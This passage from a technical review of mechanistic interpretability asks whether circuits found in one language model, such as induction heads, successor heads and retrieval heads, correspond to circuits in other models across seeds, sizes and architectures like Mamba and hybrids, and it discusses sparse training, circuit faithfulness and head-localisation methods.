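Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to avoid the problem by training models that can't easily spread a feature over many neurons. The models resemble GPT-2 and learn from Python code. After each training step, the program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights kept shrinks during training, until only about 1 in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream.

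An autoencoder imposes a different kind of sparsity. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that activation sparsity means each feature is active only occasionally, while circuit sparsity means most features are not connected to one another. Setting weights to zero guarantees circuit sparsity if we treat neurons and individual residual stream coordinates as the features.

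For each of 20 simple coding tasks, the researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

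These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

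The evidence that dense models work the same way is preliminary. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps (bridges) that translate activity between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second edit of this kind had a weaker effect. They also found that a sparse model tracks nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text, and predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The sparse model made the predicted mistakes, and so did similarly capable dense models.

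Pruning weights from a dense model after training doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on image-recognition transformers. Circuits in the dense model contained 7.3% of its heads and MLP units, and circuits in the pruned models contained 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more. In DeiT-B, the pruned circuits had 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights than the dense ones, but they made up a slightly larger share of their model's weights.

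The small circuits may also not match what the sparse models do. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* clearly reproduces the size advantage on two of three English tasks, then applies the same kind of search to a nonsense task. The circuit had to continue sentences such as "when leo went to the woods," with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task, which used "he" and "she". If the search can assemble a circuit for a rule that the model had no reason to learn, finding a small circuit is weak evidence that the model uses that circuit.

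Another test in the same post used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. In the examples used to search for circuits, the two people always differed in gender. Many of the resulting circuits chose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second person, so they failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those same-gender sentences, so it can't have been using that rule. The post replaced the activity it removed with zeros instead of averages because this gave smaller circuits. It says averages might have been more faithful, but would have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

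These objections apply more to the search for circuits than to sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be interpreted one at a time, unlike the weights of dense models. However, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) finds no strong evidence that sparse training stops models from using different circuits for different phrasings of the same task.

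### What a claim of "diffuse" must specify

Researchers who claim that no small set of parts controls a behavior need to specify whether they mean layers, heads, neurons or features, and for features, which tool produced the list. They also need to give a maximum size for the sets and describe how they searched them, because nobody can test them all. GPT-2 small, for example, has more than 700 trillion sets of ten heads. They should also state the intervention they used and how large an effect would have counted as control.

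If the claim contrasts two models, all of these choices should be the same for both. Sheng and Fu (2026) show how much can depend on them in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained two transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs, one dense and one with 75% of its weights set to zero, then extracted a circuit from each. The ten highest-scoring heads in each model overlapped heavily, but the groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance. Many heads had tied scores, and the overlap between heads also fell sharply when they broke ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. The same two circuits could support the conclusion that the models share a mechanism or that they don't, depending on how they are compared.

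A complete claim about a failure might be that, with the same patches and matched prompts in both models, four heads account for nine-tenths of it in model A, but no set of up to ten heads found by the same search accounts for more than a fifth of it in model B. Even then, a single direction in the residual stream might control the failure in model B.

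## What would make circuits in two models the same circuit?

The name mover heads in GPT-2 small are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. If someone retrained the model from a new seed and it learned exactly the same circuit, its name movers would almost certainly have different numbers. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order makes no difference. Swapping all the weights of heads 9.9 and 9.2, for example, would leave the model's output unchanged for every text. Training starts from random weights and treats all 12 heads in a layer alike, so chance determines which heads become name movers. Even if the new model again had two name movers in layer 9 and one in layer 10, the chance that they had the published numbers would be only about 1 in 792.

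Layer numbers mean more, because each layer reads what earlier layers wrote. Exchanging two layers generally changes the model's output.

Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 in Pythia-14M track which adjectives belong to which noun. Pythia-14M is the smallest model in a suite that ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The head numbers can't carry over to another model, so Trott asks which part of the finding could.

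### Five kinds of correspondence

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, since no two brains are wired identically. They classify brain cells by what they do, which genes they express, when they are active and what they connect to. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five similar axes for circuits. The table applies these axes to name movers, using illustrative claims rather than findings.

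| Axis | What the two circuits share | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The job they do | Every model has heads that copy the remaining name. |
| Position | Their layer, or their relative depth | These heads are halfway through the layers in every model. |
| Development | When they appear in training | These heads appear after about 2 billion tokens in every model. |
| Relation | How they connect to other components | These heads come right after the layer with the S-inhibition heads. |
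| Configuration | The geometry of their weights or activity | The weights of these heads lie in the same region of weight space. |

Two circuits can correspond on some axes and differ on others. Position can mean either the layer number or the fraction of the model's depth, and these differ when models have different depths. Layer 6 is halfway through a 12-layer model but less than a fifth of the way through a 32-layer one. Configuration is probably the hardest axis to test, because two models can represent the same information in different directions, which makes their weights hard to compare number by number. Trott knows of no study that has tested configuration even for induction heads, which correspond fairly well across models on the other four axes.

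Trott considers function the most important axis. Two circuits share a function if, for example, removing each of them changes its model's behavior in a similar way. Whether they do can depend on the inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, even within one model, a circuit found on one variant of a task was faithful on another variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

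### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott tested two of the axes, position and development, on one of the simplest kinds of attention head. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, Trott scored each head $h$ by its average attention to the previous token:

$$\text{score of head } h = \frac{A_{2,1} + A_{3,2} + \dots + A_{n,n-1}}{n-1}$$

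For example, $A_{3,2}$ is the head's attention weight from position 3 to position 2. A head that always attends only to the previous token scores 1.

Trott tested nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), 36 models in all. Trott ran each model on sentences from ten English stories and tracked its highest head score across 16 checkpoints saved during training.

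These heads appeared at nearly the same point in training in all four model sizes. The highest score rose sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. The average correlation between score curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes. In larger models, scores consistently began to rise slightly earlier, rose slightly faster and peaked slightly higher.

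The correlations mostly reflect the timing of that one rise. If two models jumped from zero to their final score, one at step 512 and the other at the next saved copy, step 1,000, their curves would have a correlation of about 0.87, so values of 0.95 and above show close agreement. But the saved copies were too far apart to measure small differences in timing precisely.

The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the six-layer Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, Trott found little agreement in position beyond some evidence of a peak in the middle layers.

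Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them to test whether the models depend on them. All 36 models also learned from the same data, so the shared timing may not extend to models trained on other text.

### Is a shared function enough?

Trott writes that function is probably the only axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. The other four axes describe further similarities and differences, and agreement on them can make a match more convincing. For example, two circuits that do the same job and also appear at the same point in training seem more alike than two that only do the same job.

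Which axes matter also depends on the intended use of the result. A researcher who is willing to search every new model for the circuit only needs the circuits to share a function, but an engineer who wants to monitor layer 10 of a new model without searching needs them to share a position too.

Trott answers four other objections:

- Some researchers may want to understand only one particular model. They can ignore the problem, but Trott argues that the field as a whole is looking for general findings.
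- Automated tools might make it easy to find the circuits in each new model from scratch. Researchers would then have descriptions of a great many circuits and would still need terms for comparing them.
- Previous-token heads are very simple, and the 36 models are close relatives. Trott chose an easy case on purpose, because if circuits don't correspond even here, there is little hope of finding general rules elsewhere. Success in the easy case says much less about harder ones.
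- Most developers don't release several seeds or copies saved during training. Trott concedes this, and adds that the available models aren't a representative sample of possible models either. But researchers can use Pythia and OLMo 2, and studies of position don't need copies from earlier in training.

### One method, different parts

The small networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained show how circuits can share a function and a method but differ in their parts. One of their tasks is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. A network can solve it with rotations:

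1. It picks a frequency $k$, a whole number from 1 to 56, and turns each input $a$ into a rotation by the angle $2\pi k a/113$.
2. It combines the rotations for $a$ and $b$, which gives a rotation by $2\pi k(a+b)/113$.
3. It scores every possible answer $c$ by how close the combined rotation comes to the rotation for $c$:

$$\text{score}_k(c) = 2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 2 only when $c$ is the right answer, whichever of the 56 frequencies the network uses. With $k=1$, however, an answer that is off by one still scores 1.997. Adding the scores for several frequencies widens the gap between right and wrong answers, because the right answer gets 2 at every frequency, while a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at another. Two networks can both use this method without sharing any frequencies.

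The same method can combine two reorderings of five objects if the network uses other sets of matrices instead of rotations. Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers and simple networks with one hidden layer on seven tasks, with four seeds each, and all the networks used this method.

Trained from 50 seeds on the reordering task, the simple network most often learned two sets of matrices, and sometimes more. The two most common were a set of single numbers that records only whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps, and a set of 4×4 matrices. No network learned the available set of 6×6 matrices. Transformers consistently used fewer sets than the simple networks, despite having more parameters.

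The clock makes the two forms of universality precise. Under strong universality, every network trained in the same way learns the same frequencies, so a researcher who has analyzed one network knows the parts of the next. Under weak universality, each network only has to learn some frequencies from the same list of 56, so the researcher knows the method and the possible parts but has to examine each network to see which ones it uses. The results favor the weak form, although the choice of parts is not completely arbitrary, since some sets of matrices were common and one never occurred.

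Whether two networks use the same parts also depends on how we describe those parts. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on reorderings and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, except for the set of matrices that tracks whether a reordering is odd or even. In their account, neurons test for simpler facts, such as whether the result can have object 1 in fifth place. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any reordering of five objects. When they removed the neurons that didn't fit this account, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks.

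Whether two circuits count as the same can depend on which of the two accounts is used. For one type of neuron that Stander and colleagues describe, the associated set of matrices varied between runs, although the circuits behaved identically. These would be different circuits under the matrix account but the same circuit under Stander and colleagues' account. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later proposed a third account. Since researchers can disagree this much about a network with one hidden layer, a claim that two large language models share a mechanism needs to specify which description of the mechanism it relies on.

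### When the important head moves to another layer

Language models trained from different seeds also differ in their parts. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small GPT-style designs, most from 50 seeds each. For a given head, they searched each retrained model for the head with the most similar attention pattern on the same prompts. A similarity of 1 means identical patterns.

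In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5. When the researchers allowed matches from any layer, most heads matched a head at a similar depth, but heads in the middle layers often matched one in a neighboring layer. Scores are high in early layers partly because the heads there resemble one another, so a good match is likely to exist even if no head does exactly the same job.

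Two of their other results affect how much universality we should expect. The residual stream varied less between seeds than the heads did, which suggests that different heads can write similar information into it. This comparison is rough because they measured the two kinds of similarity differently. They also found that heads in deeper models were more consistent when trained with AdamW, which keeps weights from growing too large, than with Adam. The models predicted about equally well with either algorithm, so a training choice that hardly affects performance can change how well circuits correspond.

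A shift by one layer can matter in practice. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models work out the meaning of an ambiguous word. For example, "lamb" means food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". They measured the distance between the model's vectors for "lamb" in the two sentences and tested how well it predicted people's judgments of how related the two meanings are.

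In the standard version of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning. Ablating these heads worsened the predictions more than ablating two other heads in the same layer. In nine more versions of the model, each trained from a different seed, the head that attended most strongly to the clarifying word was in layer 3 about half the time and in layer 4 the rest. In both groups, the largest changes in attention came between training steps 1,000 and 2,000.

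Someone who read only the first result might ablate the strongest head in layer 3 of a version where the important head is in layer 4. They might then see little effect and conclude that this version has no such head.

The split between layers 3 and 4 does not independently confirm Trott's result for previous-token heads. In every sentence used to find the heads, the clarifying word comes immediately before the ambiguous one, so a head that simply attends to the previous token would also score highly. One of the two heads in layer 3 seems to do this. When the sentence was changed to "friendly sort of lamb", that head attended mainly to "of", while the other still attended to "friendly".

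The larger Pythia-410M had several heads that attended to the clarifying word even when it was farther away or a different part of speech. Ablating its most promising heads had about one-thirtieth of the effect seen in Pythia-14M. Both models have heads that appear to serve the same function, but those in the larger model are more general, and the model depends on them less.

### A hallucination signal at different coordinates

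The mismatch is greater between model families. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. They used an existing measure of whether a head attends to the prompt or to the answer the model has written so far:

$$\rho = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{prompt}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{prompt}} + \bar{A}_{\text{answer}}}$$

The two terms are the head's average attention per prompt token and per answer token. Low values in certain heads are a sign that the model may be making something up.

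In one example, both models had to describe a restaurant that is closed on Mondays, and both wrote that it is open from Monday to Sunday. At the word "Sunday", both showed a clear pattern associated with hallucination, but in different heads. In head 13 of layer 30, $\rho$ was close to its maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral. Across all 1,024 pairs of heads with the same layer and head number, the correlation was 0.04. For 104 hallucinated words that occurred in both models' answers, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

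The correlations are low partly because head numbers are arbitrary, and two seeds of Llama would probably also have a low correlation. But if the same layers had high values in both models, some correlation would remain however the heads within each layer were numbered. The near-zero correlations suggest that the models' layers don't line up well on this measure either, unless layers hardly differ in their average values.

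Numbering seems to be only part of the problem, because giving corresponding heads the same label did not solve it when Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried. They paired layers at the same relative depth, then paired the heads within those layers whose average values of $\rho$ were closest. They trained a hallucination detector on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this so that each model served once as the test. They scored the detector by how often it ranked a hallucinated piece of text above a correct one, where 50% is chance. Relabeling raised the average score from 51.5% to 57.1%, still below the 59.8% they got from the models' token probabilities alone.

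Relabeling isn't enough, likely for several reasons. Renumbering one model's heads doesn't change its behavior, but two separately trained models are not renumbered copies of each other. One head in Llama may do a job that two heads share in Mistral, or that Mistral does in a layer at a different relative depth. The procedure can also pair heads that have similar averages but do different jobs, because a single average captures little of what a head does.

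Bar-Shalom and colleagues built a detector, LEMON, that works without pairing heads. The version that detected hallucinations best applies the same learned function to every head and averages the results, so a head's number and layer don't matter. It reached 69.4%, or 65.6% without token probabilities as an input. A similar detector that treated each coordinate as meaningful reached 58.7%.

These results suggest that models share a signal of hallucination that does not depend on exact coordinates. They don't show that the models share a circuit, because the researchers did not intervene on the heads. The signal may not be localized either, since LEMON averages over all heads and could be detecting small contributions from hundreds of them.

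### "Layer 10 in every model" and "a few heads in every model"

The claim "three heads in layer 10 control this behavior in every model" is far stronger than "three heads control this behavior in every model." In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, there are 4,960 ways to choose three heads from layer 10 and about 178 million ways to choose three from the whole model, so the first claim allows only about 1 in 36,000 of the possibilities that the second allows. The first claim is false for Pythia-14M, which has no layer 10. Layer 10 is also near the end of a 12-layer model but near the beginning of an 80-layer model.

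Evidence that two models have a head with the same function is not evidence that the head is in the same layer in both. Every seed of Pythia-14M had a head that attended strongly to the clarifying word, but the head's layer varied even among these nearly identical models.

The second claim is easier to support by accident, because a search through 178 million sets of three heads may well find one that seems to control the behavior on the prompts used in the search. Researchers who find such a set in a new model should test it on other prompts before counting the model as another example.

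## Which localized mechanisms have been found in many models?

The best-documented mechanism that recurs across language models is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers, and found that induction heads formed in all of them except those with only one layer.

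### How an induction head works

On a sequence A B … A, the mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

1. At B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to A and copies information about it into B's vector. That vector now records that A came just before.
2. At the second A, the induction head in a later layer looks for positions that come just after an A. The best match is B.
3. The induction head attends to B and copies it to the output, which raises the logit for B.

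An ordinary head compares the token at position $i$ with the token at an earlier position $j$. In the simplest case, an induction head computes this score instead:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = e_i^\top W\, e_{j-1}$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector for the token at position $i$, and $W$ is a learned matrix that gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens. The index is $j-1$ because the previous-token head has moved each token's information one position forward.

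This explains why models with one layer don't form induction heads, since step 2 needs the output of step 1. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the design so that each head could mix a token's key (the vector that other positions are compared with) with the previous token's key. One-layer models then became much better at using earlier text, and deeper models improved sooner in training.

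The rule works for any A and B. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice, so that no memorized phrase can help. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit. The rule can also make predictions worse on ordinary text. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". Models predicted "Potter" worse after they had formed induction heads, because they now gave "Dursley" a higher probability.

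### How strong is the evidence for induction heads?

Induction heads appeared abruptly in these models, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and in the same period the models became much better at using context. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much more accurately a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, so on average the model gave the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the 50th. The final value was nearly the same in small and large models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads appear later in training when contexts are longer.

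Two changes that happen together may have a common cause. When Olsson and colleagues ablated the induction heads in small models without MLP blocks, almost all of the advantage from context disappeared. They had no ablations for their largest models, so their evidence there is mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) fills part of this gap by zeroing all the induction heads in three Qwen2.5 models while they learned to predict artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect in any of them, so general damage from zeroing probably does not explain the result.

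What induction heads do is more universal than how they do it. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 has a second way to build an induction head. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position, such as "position 12". The induction head then shifts this by one and attends to position 13. Their own models could not do this because they don't add position information to the residual stream. Searching GPT-2 only for heads that match on the previous token could therefore miss some of its induction heads.

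Induction heads also do more in larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied repeated random tokens also attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. According to the 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLP blocks, but it still matches an earlier sequence and retrieves what followed.

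Induction heads are not always in the same layer. Olsson and colleagues found them in several layers. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined the 192 heads of a model that compresses its heads' keys and values into one shared vector. All five induction heads were in layer 12, and the previous-token heads were in layers 1 to 5. The previous-token heads still came before the induction heads, as they must if the induction heads depend on their output.

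### Successor heads

Another recurring type of head maps an item in a familiar sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "2" to "3". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested each head on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, it raised the next item's score more than that of any other item in the same sequence. They found such heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

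In the Pythia-1.4B head that Gould and colleagues studied most closely, the important features represented the last digit of a number. One feature was present for "2", "32" and "172", but also for "February" and "second". They observed similar number representations in other models and regard their results as evidence for the weak form of universality.

### The same job can pass to another head

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked whole circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints saved over 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, for each of four simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

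The tasks were to complete the sentence about Mary and John, choose the right pronoun for a named person, match a verb to its subject, and give a plausible end date for a war that began in a year such as 1732. Models of different sizes learned each task after seeing roughly the same amount of text. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, which fits Trott's finding that previous-token heads appear at about that point in Pythia. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned the Mary and John task.

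The heads that filled these roles changed even when performance didn't. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, head 9 of layer 5, lost that role late in training as head 0 of layer 11 became better at it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports similar compensation among induction heads in Pythia-160M, where some weakened while others strengthened. In Pythia-14M, the changes were small and mostly in the same direction.

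To test whether the method stayed the same despite these changes, Tigges and colleagues measured each step of the names circuit separately. For example, they divided the effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers by the effect of ablating all earlier heads' influence on the name movers. A score near 100% means that the S-inhibition heads account for nearly all of the earlier heads' influence. Scores were generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

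With a score of 50%, other routes may also contribute, and the circuits differed in some details between models. Pythia-160M did the task without duplicate token heads, which the larger models used. Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of words that have already appeared, helped Pythia choose the right name but made GPT-2 small less likely to choose it. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size, depending on the task. The lower correlations are weak evidence because there were so few model sizes.

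The results show that a role can persist in a model after the head that performed it stops doing so. They are weaker evidence for universality across model families, because all the Pythia models have similar designs and were trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues point out that harder tasks may allow more solutions, and that models might differ more on those tasks.

### Matching features in Pythia and Mamba

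Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, ran a stricter test by comparing a transformer, Pythia-160M, with a model that has no attention heads, Mamba-130M. The two models have the same tokenizer and training data, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of architecture than comparing Llama with Qwen would.

Instead of attending to earlier positions, Mamba carries a fixed-size state from one token to the next, and each layer updates its own state:

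$$h_i = F_a(c_i) \circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the state after token $i$, $c_i$ is the layer's input at that token, and $\circ$ multiplies two lists element by element. $F_a$ determines how much of the old state to keep, and $F_b$ determines what to add. A short convolution computes $c_i$ by mixing information from the current token and the three tokens before it.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on every layer of both Pythia and Mamba. They recorded the features' activity on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature with the highest correlation. These correlations averaged 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95. When the researchers compared neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity.

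Wang, Ge and colleagues provided two baselines for the average of 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba. The average was 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Most of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect 1 therefore comes from the autoencoders. Changing the seed lowers the average by a further 0.05, and changing from Pythia to Mamba lowers it by only 0.02 more.

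That last difference may be slightly too small. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia 12, so a search in Mamba had twice as many candidates and was more likely to find a good match by chance. The averages also combine simple and complex features. Correlations close to 1 were mostly for simple features that respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark. Features for broader themes usually had lower correlations, although this was also true between Pythia models trained from different seeds. Features that are active on the same text may still affect the output differently.

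Matching features usually occurred at a similar relative depth. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia was most likely to match one around layer 8 of Mamba. Results were nearly the same for RWKV-169M, which, like Mamba, carries a state from token to token, although its correlations were slightly lower.

### Mamba's version of the induction circuit

Wang, Ge and colleagues then used path patching to study how Mamba completes A B … A. They replaced the state that each layer passes to the second A with the state from a sequence where a different token had followed the first A. Doing this in layer 17 of 24, counted from zero, lowered the logit for B by 8 to 10, and doing it in layer 20 lowered it by 0.7 to 2. Replacing the state in most other layers had little effect, but in layer 12 it lowered the logit by about 2 when the two A's were 64 or 128 tokens apart.

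They then tested which token positions layer 17 gets its information from. Patching its input at the first A or at B had almost no effect, while patching it at the token after B lowered the logit by at least 9. The convolution explains this because its output at that token includes both A and B. When A appears again, the layer uses it to retrieve B from the state.

Transformers and Mamba both combine a token A with the token B that follows it, store the pair and use a later A to retrieve B. A transformer combines them at B with a previous-token head. Mamba combines them one position later with a convolution, although it could write the information at B. Wang, Ge and colleagues don't know why. They saw the same delay on the Mary-and-John task, where information about each name entered the state at the following token.

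The two circuits use the same method with different parts, as the weak form of universality predicts. Wang, Ge and colleagues compared them qualitatively and did not measure their similarity numerically. Other researchers have also localized factual recall in Mamba models.

### Retrieval in hybrid models

Many recent models are hybrids, which combine a few attention layers with many layers that carry a fixed-size state. They are useful for testing universality because both kinds of layer could do the same job.

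In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) compared how four models find information in a prompt, such as the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, two Mamba-type models and the hybrid Zamba-2-7B. In all four, some heads, which they call gather heads, summarize each answer option at its last token. Others, which they call aggregate heads, combine these summaries and pick out the right one. (For the Mamba-type models, "head" means a comparable unit that mixes information between positions.) One of the Mamba-type models had been trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, so it is not an independent example.

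They tested how much depends on these heads by cutting Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers, with only one head left in each of the last two. The pruned model still scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Removing either head lowered this to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, while the model's average on knowledge tests that don't require choosing a letter stayed at 39%. This is good evidence that the heads are specific to retrieval, but it does not show that the full model would fail without one of them, since the pruning may have removed their backups.

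The Mamba-type models needed more heads, probably because they can't switch attention between tokens as sharply. Zamba-2, the hybrid, used its attention layers to combine the summaries. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) found an even sharper division of labor in three other hybrids, two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini. Retrieval fell to 0% without the attention layers but remained nearly perfect with just 15% of the attention heads. Michalak and Abreu concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on attention.

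Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, show that this conclusion is too strong for newer hybrids. They tested Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0 models, including a Granite mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The models had to look up a word in a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood". Removing just the first fixed-state layer lowered accuracy to 5% or less, even with every attention layer intact.

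Zeng and colleagues found a circuit with three parts. In Qwen3.5-9B, a block of fixed-state layers at the start preserves the identity of each word. Layers 16 to 18, which they call the Address block, identify which entry the question is about. The next attention layer uses this result to find the entry and copy its value. When they took the Address block's output from a question about "banana" and inserted it into one about "ginger", the model gave banana's value. This worked for 97 to 99% of pairs, depending on the prompt wording.

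Removing the same block halved the model's preference for the right answer but left accuracy at 100% on the standard prompts. Later attention layers made up for the loss. Removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 13% in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in Granite-4.0-1B. A researcher who compared the models only by removing blocks could conclude that only the small models have the circuit.

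Zeng and colleagues also replaced Granite's Address block with Qwen's, without changing either model's weights, and retrieval accuracy recovered to 92–94%. This is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a correlation, because Qwen's computation worked inside Granite even though the two families use different kinds of fixed-state layer. But the circuit is less compact in the larger Qwen3.5 models, where the work of the Address block is spread over a chain of blocks, each guiding a different attention layer.

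Retrieval can also stay localized when researchers convert a transformer into a hybrid. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) kept the 20 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B that mattered most for retrieval and replaced the other 492 with fixed-state heads. Removing a single head severely damaged retrieval for 11 of the 20 kept heads, but for only 5 of the 492 replacements. This is weaker evidence for universality, because the researchers built the hybrid around heads they already knew were important.

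### Five heads for mathematics

Copying a token and looking up a word are narrow tasks. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether broader abilities, such as solving math problems and writing code, also depend on a few heads. The study tested three Llama and three Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so removing them one at a time takes 1,024 tests. Bair and colleagues needed only about 100. In each test they removed about 20 heads at once and measured how well the model solved a sample of problems, varying the set so that every head was missing from about two tests. They then estimated each head's effect with a method called Lasso regression:

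$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\left\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\right\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

The list $y$ contains the model's scores on the $M$ tests, and $\beta_0$ is the estimated score with no heads removed. Each row of the table $\Phi$ records one test, with a 1 for every head removed and a 0 for every head kept. The unknown $x_j$ is the change in score from removing head $j$. The first term favors values that reproduce the scores, and the second penalizes every value that isn't zero. With 1,024 unknowns and 100 tests, many sets of values would fit, and the penalty selects one in which only a few heads affect the score.

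The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects add up. The second assumption fails for heads that back each other up. A test can reveal such a pair only by removing both heads, and there is about a 4% chance that at least one of 100 tests will do so. The method will therefore mostly find heads without backups.

Bair and colleagues removed the five highest-ranked heads for each ability and tested the models again. They used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

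| Model | GSM8K score before | Points lost | MBPP score before | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 40.6 | 58.4 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 40.8 | 46.2 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | 22.8 | 32.2 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 | 23.3 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 | 60.5 | 37.6 | 34.9 |
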